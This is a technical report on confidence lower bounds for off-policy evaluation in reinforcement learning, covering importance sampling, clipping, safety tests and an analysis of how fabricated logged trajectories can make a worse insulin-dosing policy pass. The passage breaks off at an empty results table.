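# Lower bounds on a new policy's return when the logged data may be corrupted

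## What is being bounded, and how logged data go wrong

High-confidence off-policy evaluation uses records of one decision rule to judge how well a different rule would do, without running it. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to make sequences of decisions from the results of earlier ones. The result is a confidence lower bound, a number computed from the records that exceeds the new rule's true average result with probability at most δ, where δ is small and fixed in advance. The usual derivations of such bounds assume that the records are genuine. A few false records, whether from an intruder or a faulty sensor, can push the bound above the true average and lead an organisation to adopt a harmful rule.

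Suppose a clinic treats people with type 1 diabetes, who make too little insulin and inject a dose before each meal. The clinic uses a rule to set doses and has records from patients who followed it, and someone proposes a new rule. Trying the new rule on patients would show whether it is better, but too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), so a trial of a bad rule would harm the patients in it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, simulated this choice with a detailed model of human metabolism. A conventional learning algorithm often proposed dosing rules that made hypoglycaemia more common, even though its objective penalised every instance. An algorithm that changed the rule only when the old records provided enough statistical evidence never proposed such a harmful rule in 200 trials, and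 it still found improvements with three to six months of data.

The clinic's rule is called a policy, written π. For each state (the blood sugar reading and the size of the meal), it gives the probability of each action (a dose). One day of treatment produces one trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards, where a reward is a number that scores the result of a step. The return of a trajectory, g, is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. For convenience, returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The expected return, J(π), is the average return over all the days that π might produce. The policy already in use is the behaviour policy, πb, and the new one is the evaluation policy, πe. The logged data are the n trajectories collected under πb. The clinic wants a lower bound on J(πe) but has no trajectories from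 πe.

### Reweighting the old records

A day on which the patient happened to take the doses that πe favours is good evidence about πe, and a day of doses that πe avoids is poor evidence. Importance sampling turns this into arithmetic. Take a day with two meals and two possible doses. Under πb the patient takes the low dose with probability 0.8 and the high dose with probability 0.2 at each meal; under πe the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. (Both rules ignore the blood sugar reading, which no sane rule would do, but it keeps the table short. The returns are invented too.)

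| Doses | Probability under πb | Probability under πe | Importance weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| low, high | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| high, low | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| high, high | 0.04 | 0.36 | 9 | 0.2 |

Multiplying probabilities by returns and adding the products gives J(πb) = 0.52 and J(πe) = 0.44, so the new rule is worse. The clinic does not know J(πe) and has to estimate it from days when it used πb.

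The importance weight is the probability of the day's doses under πe divided by their probability under πb. A low dose contributes a ratio of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and a high dose 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the weight of the day is the product of its two ratios. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general derivation. The probability of a whole trajectory is a long product: the probability of the first state, and then for each step the policy's probability of the action and the body's probability of responding with a particular reward and next state. Dividing the product for πe by the product for πb cancels every factor that belongs to the body, because the same body responds to the same dose under either rule. What remains is

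w = ∏ πe(aₜ | sₜ) / πb(aₜ | sₜ),

and the clinic can compute it without any model of metabolism. The weights correct the average because, for every trajectory h,

Pr(h | πb) · w(h) · g(h) = Pr(h | πe) · g(h),

and the right-hand side, summed over all h, is J(πe). This works only if πb gives some probability to every action that πe might take. If no patient ever took the high dose, reweighting cannot supply the missing days.

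The importance sampling (IS) estimate is the average of the weighted returns, (1/n) Σ wᵢgᵢ. Suppose the clinic has 25 days in exactly the proportions of the table, with 16 days of two low doses, 8 of one each, and 1 of two high doses. The weighted returns add up to 2 + 7.2 + 1.8 = 11, so the IS estimate is 11/25 = 0.44, the correct value. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. Here that sum is also 25, so both estimates are 0.44.

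IS and WIS can give different estimates when chance makes the sample unrepresentative. About 36 per cent of all 25-day samples would contain no day with two high doses. Without that one day, IS falls to 9.2/24 = 0.38, while WIS rises to 9.2/16 = 0.575, above the old rule's 0.52. IS is unbiased, meaning that its errors cancel over many repetitions. WIS is biased, as Thomas shows with the extreme case of a single trajectory. The weight then cancels, so WIS equals that trajectory's return, which estimates J(πb) rather than J(πe). The bias fades as n grows. But WIS always stays between 0 and 1, and *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) reports that it works better in practice and needs less data.

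The weights are moderate over two meals, but ten high doses in a row have a weight of 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and πb produces such a run about once in ten million trajectories. Thomas illustrates the effect with a program that moves about a four-by-four board for up to 100 steps. The behaviour policy moved at random, and the evaluation policy was much better. IS estimated the evaluation policy's return from 500,000 trajectories as 0.900, which was correct to three decimal places. But about 70 per cent of the weighted returns were close to zero and the largest was 68.261, although their true average cannot exceed 1. Such quantities are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough to make ordinary averages unreliable, even when every record is genuine.

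Estimating a new policy's return is harder from medical records than from half a million simulated games. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used records from 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors chose among 25 combinations of treatment every four hours, up to 20 times per patient. A policy that always picks one definite treatment gives a weight of zero to every patient whose doctors departed from it even once, so only a tiny fraction of the histories counted. Unweighted estimates ranged over many orders of magnitude, though the true value had to lie between −100 and 100. The same problem can occur with short histories. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied stroke treatment with only two decision points and six options,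 and found an effective sample size of 0.21 per cent, which means the weighted average over 44,894 patients was about as precise as a plain average over 94.

### The Hoeffding bound and the safety test

An estimate does not tell the clinic how far chance may have lifted it. The simplest tool for that is Hoeffding's inequality. Take n independent values, each between 0 and b, with a common mean μ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

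μ ≥ (average of the n values) − b√(ln(1/δ)/2n).

For weighted returns, the average is the IS estimate, μ is J(πe), and b is the largest possible weighted return. The running example from here on uses 1,500 trajectories, the number Ozisik and Thomas start with in their experiments, and δ = 0.05, a typical choice. The slack (the amount to subtract) is then b√(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 1,500)), or about 0.0316b.

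The slack is proportional to b. In the two-meal clinic b is 9, because a day with two high doses could, as far as the clinic knows, have a return of 1. The slack is then 0.28, so an IS estimate of 0.44 gives a lower bound of 0.16. This bound is valid but not tight, meaning that it is not close to the true value. With ten meals a day b is 59,049 and the slack is about 1,866, although the quantity being bounded lies between 0 and 1. For Thomas's board game b is 8.889 × 10⁵⁹, and the slack is about 10⁵⁷ even with half a million trajectories. Collecting more data reduces the slack slowly, since halving it takes four times as many records. Clipping, which replaces every weight above a threshold c with c, made such bounds usable.

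Hoeffding's inequality does not strictly apply to WIS, because the terms share a denominator and so are not independent, and because the estimator's expected value is not J(πe). Szepesvári (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, lists both problems and adds that the inequality does not apply to IS either when the weights are unbounded. People do put WIS estimates into the formula, but the resulting bound is approximate and lacks the strict guarantee.

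Thomas insists that the 95 per cent applies to the procedure: of all the datasets that πb might have produced, at most 5 per cent lead to a bound above the true value of J(πe). If the clinic's bound comes out at 0.16, this does not mean that the new rule has a 95 per cent chance of an expected return above 0.16, because J(πe) is a fixed number that either lies above 0.16 or does not.

A safety test accepts πe only if the lower bound reaches a required level, usually J(πb), and otherwise keeps the old policy. Ozisik and Thomas treat J(πb) as known; in practice the user may substitute a cautious upper estimate. The test can go wrong by accepting a worse policy or by rejecting a better one, and δ limits only the probability of wrong acceptance. A test that rejects everything would therefore satisfy the guarantee, and a test with a loose bound comes close to doing so. In the two-meal clinic,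 J(πb) is 0.52 and the slack is 0.28, so the IS estimate would have to reach 0.80 before any new rule could pass. Someone who tampers with the data could aim to cause either error. Ozisik and Thomas concentrate on wrong acceptance because wrong rejection doesn't put a worse policy into use, although it does keep patients on an inferior rule.

### How records become false

The 5 per cent covers only bad luck in drawing days from πb, not logged days that never happened or that happened differently from how they were recorded.

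In the simplest case, the logged data contain k fabricated trajectories in addition to the n genuine ones. Ozisik and Thomas analyze this case, and their α-security guarantee applies to safety tests run on data with such additions. The corruption need not be deliberate. They give the example of an incorrectly configured insulin pump, which can record a morning of worthless data.

Replacement is slightly different, because k false trajectories take the place of k genuine ones and n stays the same. A clerk does this by accident when entering a treatment under the wrong patient's name or writing down the wrong drug. Ozisik and Thomas observe that once an attacker has decided what to remove, the remaining task is to decide what to add, as before. But removal alone can also change the estimate. In the 25-day sample, losing the only day with two high doses moved WIS from 0.44 to 0.575.

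Corruption can also consist of small errors spread across many records that are otherwise genuine. A glucose sensor that has drifted by a few units shifts every reading. Software that extracts data from doctors' handwritten notes, the source of some sepsis datasets, introduces scattered errors. The total size of the changes is then a better measure than the number of false records, since k may equal n. The effect also depends on which field is wrong. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) describes problems with one decision per record, where the log holds the context, the action, the reward and the probability with which the old policy chose that action. An error in this probability directly changes the weight. If 0.2 becomes 0.02 for one of two high doses, the ratio for that meal rises from 3 to 30 and the weight of the day from 9 to 90.

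Sometimes the states and actions are right and only the rewards are false, as when a sensor fails overnight and misses a hypoglycaemic episode. One such error can make the worse rule look far better than the old one. If the day with two high doses is logged with a return of 1 instead of 0.2, both IS and WIS rise from 0.44 to 0.73. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) analyses an adversary who alters observed rewards in one-decision problems. False rewards differ from heavy-tailed rewards, which are extreme but real.

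Statisticians often model occasional false rewards or records with Huber contamination, in which each record comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary one with probability ε. With ε = 0.01, a file of 1,500 days contains about 15 false ones, scattered at random. This model suits failing sensors and careless typing. An attacker who reads the file first and then picks the 15 most useful days to falsify is more dangerous, and a method that withstands random contamination may not withstand this attack. In both cases, ε is a convenient measure of how much of the data is corrupted. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025), for example, splits its data into a clean share 1 − ε and a corrupted share ε.

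Genuine records can also mislead. In Rhee's stroke data, an apparent improvement of 0.0101 over the physicians' choices shrank to 0.0025, statistically indistinguishable from zero, after he adjusted the reward for the patients' initial condition. Thomas mentions outdated records, such as treatment results from before a bacterium became resistant. Protection against false entries does not help in either case, because neither involves any.

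### Why nobody can simply delete the false records

The analyst can delete a physically impossible record, such as one with a negative blood sugar. To judge the other records, the analyst would have to know how probable each day is under πb, which depends on how the body responds to insulin. Nobody knows that response exactly, and importance sampling is attractive because it doesn't require knowing it. Ozisik and Thomas conclude that without the transition and reward functions, a practitioner cannot tell a fabricated trajectory from a real one, and rare real events may look fabricated. Domain knowledge may help, but someone has to work out how for each domain.

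Losing rare genuine records also does the most damage to the estimate. The day with two high doses occurs once in 25 days under πb but makes up 36 per cent of days under πe. An analyst who removed it as an outlier would get a WIS estimate of 0.575 and conclude that the worse rule was better. The weighted return of 68.261 in Thomas's board game was genuine, though it looks like a mistake next to an average of 0.9. Without values like it, the average would have been wrong.

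A bound can allow generously for chance and still give little protection against false data. If 1 per cent of the records are replacements, each of which lifts a weighted return from 0 to b, the average rises by 0.01b. With 1,500 records, the bound's slack of 0.0316b is larger than that rise, but the slack is needed to absorb chance error. Only 0.0216b is left for that purpose, and for a margin that small Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error probability of at most 25 per cent, not 5. With 150,000 records and the same 1 per cent of replacements, the slack shrinks to 0.0032b, and the rise caused by the false records is about three times as large. Waiting for more data of the same quality therefore leaves the clinic worse off.

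## Clipping for tighter bounds on genuine data, 2013–2015

In this field, clipping was used to handle large weights in genuine data years before anyone used it against corrupted data. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013) estimated how changes to the advertising on the Bing search engine would affect clicks and revenue. An advertisement needed a minimum score to appear above the search results, and for the experiment they multiplied this minimum by a random number on each page. For 95 per cent of pages, the multiplier lay between 0.52 and 1.74. They collected 22 million pages over five weeks and reweighted them to estimate what other multipliers would have produced. As a check, they ran a second group of pages with the minimum lowered by about 18 per cent, and the measured results closely matched the estimates.

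Here too, a few pages with very large weights could dominate the average. Bottou and colleagues therefore chose a threshold R and set every weight that reached it to zero. They called this clipping, although in this report the word means lowering a large weight to the threshold. They set R to the fifth-largest weight in the data, which gave consistent results in practice. They acknowledge in a footnote that the theory requires choosing R before seeing the data.

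### Why clipping keeps a lower bound valid

Let X be the weighted return of one trajectory, and let Y = min(X, c) be its clipped value. If X is at most c, then Y equals X. If X is larger, then Y equals c, which is less than X. So Y ≤ X for every trajectory, and the averages obey the same inequality:

E[Y] ≤ E[X] = J(πe).

If a number L, computed from clipped values, exceeds E[Y] with probability at most δ, then it also exceeds J(πe) with probability at most δ, because E[Y] ≤ J(πe). The proof does not depend on how much the clipping removed.

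The same argument applies to setting large weights to zero. It also applies to clipping the weights instead of the weighted returns, as long as no return is negative. If a return were −1, reducing its weight from 9 to 2 would raise the product from −9 to −2. Rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 ensures that none are negative.

The last step fails for an upper bound, because a number above E[Y] may still be below E[X]. In the two-meal clinic, the weighted returns are 0.125, 0.9 and 1.8, and clipping them at 1 lowers their expected value from 0.44 to 0.408. With enough data, an upper bound on the clipped mean would be just above 0.408, which is below the true J(πe) of 0.44.

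Bottou and colleagues corrected their upper bound by adding the most that the discarded records could have contributed. If the clinic discards the days with two high doses, the expected value falls to 0.368. Those days make up 36 per cent of days under πe, and as far as the clinic knows their return could be 1, so J(πe) lies between 0.368 and 0.728. With R fixed, collecting more data in the same way would not narrow this range, and the clinic would have to give high doses more often. Thomas suggests another way to get an upper bound, by computing a lower bound for the shortfall 1 − g, where g is the return, and subtracting it from 1.

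A lower bound also stays valid when πb never takes some action that πe might take, a gap that would make an estimate unreliable. The trajectories with that action are missing from the average, but their returns cannot be negative, so their absence can only lower the expected value, though it may leave the bound very loose.

### The 2015 inequality

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, reached a similar idea independently. They clip the weighted returns, and they replace large values with c instead of zero. With a single threshold for all n trajectories, their inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

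J(πe) ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n),

where Ȳ is the average of the clipped values and V is their sample variance.

The second term allows for values as large as c that the sample may happen to lack. It is proportional to the range, like the slack in Hoeffding's inequality, but it shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The third term allows for the variation in the sample. It shrinks only as 1/√n, but it grows with c only if the clipped values spread out. Bounds of this type that use the measured variance are called empirical Bernstein bounds. Maurer and Pontil published the underlying one in 2009, and the 2015 inequality reduces to theirs when c equals the largest possible value b. Thomas and colleagues added the clipping and allowed a different threshold for each trajectory, so that the records can come from several old policies.

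A clinic with four meals a day shows what the threshold does. The dose probabilities are the same as before, so days with zero to four high doses have weights of 0.0625, 0.375, 2.25, 13.5 and 81. To keep the arithmetic short, let every day have a return of 0.5, which makes J(πe) 0.5 as well. The clinic knows only that returns lie between 0 and 1, so b is 81. Assume that its 1,500 days fall exactly in the proportions that πb gives, fractions of a day included. About 38 of them have three high doses, and two or three have four. With δ = 0.05 the inequality gives:

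| Threshold c | Average of clipped values | Subtracted for range | Subtracted for variance | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.286 |
| 6.75 | 0.446 | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.329 |
| 20 | 0.467 | 0.115 | 0.094 | 0.258 |
| 40.5 | 0.500 | 0.233 | 0.136 | 0.132 |
| 81 | 0.500 | 0.465 | 0.136 | −0.101 |

Raising the threshold c from 1 to 6.75 tightens the bound because the average rises by more than the two subtracted terms do. At 6.75 the threshold equals the weighted return of a day with three high doses, so clipping affects only the two or three days with four high doses. Raising it further adds little to the average, while the range term keeps growing. The last row gives the Maurer–Pontil bound without clipping. Hoeffding's inequality would give about −2.06.

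The best threshold depends on the amount of data. With 150,000 days in the same proportions, it rises to 40.5 and the bound is 0.484. Thomas found the same dependence in samples from a skewed distribution, where setting the threshold too high loosened the bound most when there were few samples.

### Choosing the threshold

The inequality assumes that the threshold c is fixed in advance. Trying many thresholds on the full data and keeping the one that gives the highest bound makes c depend on the same values that it clips. Those values are then not independent of one another after clipping, so the proof no longer holds. Thomas classes the method of Bottou and colleagues as approximate for this reason.

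Thomas and colleagues instead set aside one twentieth of the trajectories to choose c. They measure the average and variance on this small part for each possible c, put them into the inequality together with the number of remaining trajectories, and pick the c with the highest predicted bound. They then compute the actual bound from the remaining trajectories. They also require c to be at least 1, since the true mean cannot exceed 1.

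A poor choice of c makes the bound loose but never invalid. The choice could easily be poor in the four-meal clinic, where the one twentieth of the data set aside to choose c is 75 days, with about two days of three high doses and probably none of four. In his dissertation, Thomas sets aside one fifth instead, reasoning that this wastes at most 20 per cent of the data, but he still calls the scheme ad hoc. Work after 2020 replaced the hard threshold with smooth functions of the weight.

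### The comparison with older bounds

Thomas and colleagues compared four bounds using 100,000 trajectories from the mountain car problem, a standard test in which a weak car must reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest in the sample was about 316, but a run of the most extreme action ratios could in principle have produced a value above a billion.

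| Bound | What its width depends on | 95 per cent lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Maurer–Pontil | largest possible value and sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson–Massart | the whole set of observed values | 0.055 |
| Clipped, 2015 | threshold and variance after clipping | 0.154 |

The true value cannot be negative, so the first two results are useless. The Anderson–Massart bound does not depend on the largest possible value. It sorts the observed values and allows for an error of √(ln(2/δ)/2n) in their distribution, which is 0.43 per cent here. For non-negative values, this amounts to setting the largest 0.43 per cent, about 430 trajectories, to zero before averaging, which lowers the bound greatly when a few large values make up much of the mean. In the four-meal clinic, the allowance is 3.5 per cent, which sets every day with three or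 four high doses to zero, and the bound is 0.254, compared with 0.329 for the best threshold. The Anderson–Massart bound also requires all trajectories to come from one policy.

The best threshold for the mountain car data was about 100, so clipping at that level affected only the extreme end of the tail. Thomas later compared his method with that of Bottou and colleagues in the simulated four-by-four gridworld that produced the weighted return of 68.261. His bounds were tighter in every experiment, even though their method gives only approximate bounds, which might have been expected to be tighter. He could not tell whether the advantage came from the choice of threshold or from replacing large values with c instead of zero.

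For a more realistic test, Thomas and colleagues trained a simulator on data from a large company's website. At each of 20 steps, a policy chose between two classes of advertisement, and the return was the number of clicks. The old policy had an expected return of 0.0765 clicks and the new one 0.086. With two million trajectories the clipped bound was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement, and with five million it was 0.0803. The Hoeffding bound never rose above −22.

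Even so, the lower bound certified only about 5 per cent of the real improvement with two million trajectories, and about 40 per cent with five million. A website with several hundred thousand visitors a day can collect that much data within weeks, but a clinic cannot. However, a clinic's rewards may be less sparse than clicks, which followed only about 0.4 per cent of the advertisements.

### Proposing a policy and testing it

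So far we have assumed that the new policy was chosen without using the logged data. If an algorithm searches the data for a promising policy and then tests it on the same data, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the search considers only two policies, both worse than the old one, and accepts either if it passes the test. Each has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, so the chance of a mistake can be as high as 10 per cent. It can be higher still in a real search, which compares far more policies.

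Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, avoid this by splitting the trajectories. They use one fifth to search for a single candidate policy and the other four fifths to test its safety once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns no policy and the old one stays in use. With 1,500 trajectories, the clinic would use 300 for the search and 1,200 for the test.

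For each policy, the algorithm uses the small part of the data to predict the lower bound that the large part will give in the later test. Among the policies with a high enough predicted bound, it picks the one with the highest WIS estimate. If none qualifies, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound. WIS is biased, but the bias can only lead to a poor candidate, because a separate test determines whether the candidate is accepted.

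With little data, the search tends to find policies that look good on the 300 trajectories but fail on the 1,200. To reduce this overfitting, Thomas and colleagues keep the candidate close to the old policy and use cross-validation (repeated trials on held-out portions of the search data) to decide how close. On the mountain car, the clipped-bound version found safe improvements from 900 trajectories, or 400 with cross-validation. With 50 trajectories and no cross-validation, it never changed the policy.

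They also ran the procedure repeatedly, so that each accepted policy collected data for the next round. The version they recommend keeps using old test data, so earlier test results influence which policies are tested later. This weakens the strict guarantee, but they accepted it because they expected the clipped bound to be conservative enough to outweigh the error. In their trials, the rate of wrong acceptances was below 0.6 per cent, against the 5 per cent allowed.

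### Cheaper bounds with weaker guarantees

An error rate so far below the limit suggests that the bounds are looser than necessary. Two standard statistical methods give tighter bounds by making an extra assumption. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns follows a normal distribution. It subtracts a multiple of the standard error from that average, with no term for the range. In the four-meal clinic, its lower bound is 0.418, compared with 0.329 for the best clipped bound.

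The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average from the data. It draws n trajectories from the file at random with replacement, computes the estimate, and repeats this about 2,000 times. In the simplest version, the 95 per cent lower bound is the 5th percentile of these estimates. Thomas and colleagues use a refined version called BCa, which corrects for bias and skew. Unlike the exact inequalities, the bootstrap also works for WIS.

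Both methods have an error rate of roughly δ, without a guarantee that it is at most δ. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use them semi-safe. To test the approximation, Thomas drew samples from a distribution with a long upper tail and computed 95 per cent lower bounds on its mean, repeating this a million times. The exact bounds never exceeded the true mean. The t-test's error rate was below 5 per cent with few samples and approached 5 per cent with many. BCa's error rate stayed close to 5 per cent but was usually above it.

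In exchange, they need much less data. BCa supported improvements from as few as 50 trajectories in the policy improvement experiments. Thomas and colleagues defend BCa by noting that medical researchers commonly rely on it. This is only partly reassuring, because few medical measurements vary as much as importance weights.

Because WIS stays close to J(πb) when there are few trajectories, its bootstrap bound is often too high if πe is worse than πb. Thomas argues that this does little harm in a safety test, because the bound is then effectively a lower bound on J(πb) and will seldom exceed it. The argument fails if the clinic uses the bound for another purpose, such as checking that a cheaper rule meets a standard lower than J(πb).

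Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, reduced the need for data further. For each resampled file, they built a model of how the environment responds to actions, ran πe in the model, and recorded its average return. On the mountain car and on a second task, in which an agent moves between cliffs, this gave tighter bounds from less data than bootstrapping importance sampling estimates. However, the model can introduce an error that more data may never remove. When they deliberately used a type of model that could not represent the cliff task correctly, the bound settled well below the true value. This error was safe because it made the bound too low, but another wrong model could just as well make it too high. They derived a limit on the size of this error, but it was too loose to subtract from the bound.

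Hanna and colleagues also bootstrapped a combined estimator that uses a model only to reduce the variance of WIS. It converges to the right value even if the model is wrong, but in small samples it is biased towards J(πb), as WIS is. They recommend exact bounds when safety must be strictly guaranteed and there is enough data. When the action probabilities under πb are unknown, as with doctors' past decisions, importance sampling is impossible, and they suggest the model-based bootstrap may be the only option.

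All these methods assume that every trajectory in the file came from πb or, with several old policies, from the policy recorded next to it. The 2015 inequality requires each weighted return to have an expected value of at most J(πe). Genuine trajectories meet this condition because of how the weights cancel, but fabricated ones may not. The bootstrap is as likely to draw any false record as any true one, and a model learns from both. Clipping limits how much one record can add to the average, and Ozisik and Thomas later built a defence on that, but the 2015 rule chooses c only to maximize the bound. In the four-meal clinic with c = 6.75, an invented day of four high doses counts for 6.75, the same as a real one.

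## One false trajectory: the security analysis of 2020

Ozisik and Thomas asked how many records that did not come from πb someone would have to add before a worse policy passed the safety test. One invented trajectory among 1,500 genuine ones was enough with WIS, while IS took 49, although the larger number is poor evidence that IS is safer. Ozisik explains in *Research Statement* that the analysis assumes an attacker, even though most bad data are accidental, because a method that withstands the worst records anyone could add will also withstand faulty ones.

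### The attacker

The attacker adds k invented trajectories to the n genuine ones. They do not alter or delete genuine trajectories, and they do not influence which πe the clinic proposes. They know everything the safety test receives: both policies, J(πb), the dataset, δ, the choice between IS and WIS, and the inequality that turns the estimate into a bound. The clinic then runs the test on all n + k trajectories without knowing which are false. The attacker wants the test to accept a policy it should reject, so the analysis assumes that J(πe) is below J(πb).

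Formally, an attack is a function m that takes a dataset D and a number k and returns m(D, k), which is D with k trajectories added. The security guarantee has to hold for every such function, so it does not depend on guessing what a real attacker would try.

### Security as a margin

Let L(D) be the confidence lower bound on J(πe) computed from a dataset D. The ordinary safety test accepts πe if L(D) ≥ J(πb). For given policies and given values of n and k, a test is α-secure if, for every attack m,

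Pr(L(m(D, k)) ≥ J(πb) + α) < δ.

The probability is over the random draw of the n genuine trajectories. If the clinic raises the required level by α, a worse policy passes with probability below δ, whatever k trajectories the attacker adds. A smaller α means a more robust test. The definition assumes that πb gives nonzero probability to every action that πe might take. It also assumes that the test is safe on clean data, meaning that a worse policy passes with probability below δ without any margin.

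The clinic gets this protection only if it raises the required level. If it keeps the level at J(πb), it gets a weaker guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an accepted policy is at most α worse than the old one. Ozisik and Thomas establish a value of α by showing that k added trajectories cannot raise the bound by more than α. So if the corrupted data give a bound of J(πb), the genuine data alone would have given at least J(πb) − α.

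Every test is α-secure for an infinite α, because no bound reaches an infinite level. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so only small values of α are useful. In the two-meal clinic, J(πb) is 0.52, so a margin above 0.48 would require an expected return above 1. A conference reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper noticed that its formulas seem to almost always give values above 1. Ozisik and Thomas agree that the values are usually at least 1, and take this to mean that an attacker can easily make the worst possible policy look like the best.

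WIS does not meet the condition about clean data, because its terms are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality gives only an approximate bound. Ozisik and Thomas still wanted to include WIS, because practitioners are more likely to use it. They call a test quasi-α-secure if, for every attack m,

Pr(L(m(D, k)) ≥ J(πb) + α) ≤ Pr(L(D) ≥ J(πb)).

The right-hand side is the ordinary test's error rate on clean data, whatever that rate is. If a WIS test wrongly accepts a policy 12 per cent of the time on clean data, it is quasi-α-secure as long as the attacked test with the higher level wrongly accepts it no more than 12 per cent of the time. Quasi-α-security implies α-security for a test that is safe on clean data, but for WIS it limits only the additional harm from an attack.

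### The most damaging trajectory

Suppose the attacker adds k copies of one trajectory with weight w and return g. The IS bound becomes

(Σwᵢgᵢ + kwg)/(n + k) − b√(ln(1/δ)/2(n + k)).

Here b is the largest possible weighted return. The clinic calculates it from the two policies, so adding trajectories does not change it. Raising either w or g therefore raises the bound, so the attacker should choose the largest possible weight, denoted i*, and the largest possible return, which is 1.

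The WIS estimate becomes (Σwᵢgᵢ + kwg)/(Σwᵢ + kw), a weighted average of the returns. Increasing the false trajectory's weight w moves this average towards its return g, which helps the attacker only if g is above the current estimate and never hurts if g = 1. The same trajectory is therefore best in both cases, and the attacker gains nothing by adding k different trajectories instead of k copies of this one.

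The attacker can easily find this trajectory by taking the state and action with the largest ratio πe/πb and, if that ratio exceeds 1, repeating the pair until the trajectory ends. This requires both policies but no model of metabolism. In the two-meal clinic, the result is a day of two high doses, with weight 9 and a logged return of 1. With ten meals a day, it is ten high doses, with weight 59,049.

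The false trajectory may be physically absurd. If the policies depended on blood sugar, the invented patient would have identical readings before every meal and still end the day with a perfect score. An expert might reject such a record, but the safety test has no rule for doing so.

### How far the bound can rise

Let s(n) stand for √(ln(1/δ)/2n), and let A be the average weighted return in the genuine data. Since b equals i*, the IS bound before the attack is A − i*s(n). After it, the bound is

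(nA + ki*)/(n + k) − i*s(n + k).

Subtracting the first from the second gives a rise of

i*(s(n) − s(n + k)) + k(i* − A)/(n + k).

This is largest when A = 0, that is, when none of the genuine records contributes anything. The largest possible rise is therefore

i*(√(ln(1/δ)/2n) − √(ln(1/δ)/2(n + k)) + k/(n + k)).

The last term comes from the false records' share of the average. The two square roots appear because the test counts the false records in its sample size, which reduces its allowance for chance. For n = 1,500, k = 49 and δ = 0.05, the smaller allowance adds only 0.0005 inside the brackets, while the last term adds 0.0316.

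For WIS the estimate never exceeds 1, so b is 1 and the slack does not grow with i*. If W is the estimate from genuine data, the false records raise it by ki*(1 − W)/(Σwᵢ + ki*). Ozisik and Thomas take the worst case, in which W is 0 and the genuine weights add up to only imin, the smallest possible weight. The largest rise in the bound is then at most

√(ln(1/δ)/2n) − √(ln(1/δ)/2(n + k)) + ki*/(imin + ki*).

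Applied to the clinic with 1,500 genuine days, the two formulas give:

| Meals a day | Largest weight i* | IS, k = 1 | IS, k = 49 | WIS, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.006 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.055 | 2.6 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 40 | 1,898 | 1.00 |

For IS, the required margin grows in proportion to i*, which grows exponentially with the number of decisions. To guard against one false record, a two-meal clinic could add 0.006 to its required level with little downside, but a ten-meal clinic would have to add 40. For WIS, the margin never goes much above 1, but a margin of 1 is already too large to be useful.

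Both formulas are upper limits, because the exact worst case depends on which trajectories πb can produce. Nobody knows this, so Ozisik and Thomas take the maximum over every conceivable dataset. For WIS, the resulting limit is much too high when the weights are moderate. Every genuine weight is at least imin, so 1,500 of them sum to at least 1,500 times imin, which is 375 in the two-meal clinic. One false trajectory with weight 9 can then raise the estimate by at most 9/384, or 0.023, whereas the formula gives 0.97. With ten meals, the smallest weight is about 0.001, so the sum may be as low as 1.5 and the correction makes no practical difference.

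Ozisik and Thomas suggest using the formulas to choose between candidate policies. If two candidates look equally promising, the clinic should prefer the one with the smaller possible rise. For IS, this is the policy with the smaller i*, whose action probabilities never exceed those of πb by a large factor.

### The experiment

Ozisik and Thomas tested the attack on two problems. In the first, a program starts in the top-left corner of a 3×3 grid and tries to reach the bottom-right corner. It receives a reward of 1 for arriving, discounted for each step it took, and nothing otherwise.

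The second is a simulation of type 1 diabetes, a Python version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. An insulin pump calculates the dose before a meal from two settings, CR and CF. CR reflects how much carbohydrate a unit of insulin covers, and CF reflects how far a unit lowers blood sugar. A policy is a pair of triangular distributions from which the program draws the two settings, with CR between 5 and 50 and CF between 1 and 31. Each trajectory is a single decision followed by a return, which is lower the further blood sugar is from its best level. The attacker picks the pair of settings whose probability under πe is highest relative to its probability under πb, and logs it k times with a return of 1.

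For each problem, they chose a behaviour policy and a worse evaluation policy, and estimated both policies' expected returns from 10,000 runs. They then generated 1,500 genuine trajectories, added k false ones, computed the Hoeffding bound, and compared it with J(πb), with no margin. They averaged the bound over 750 trials for values of k up to 150.

| | Grid-world | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
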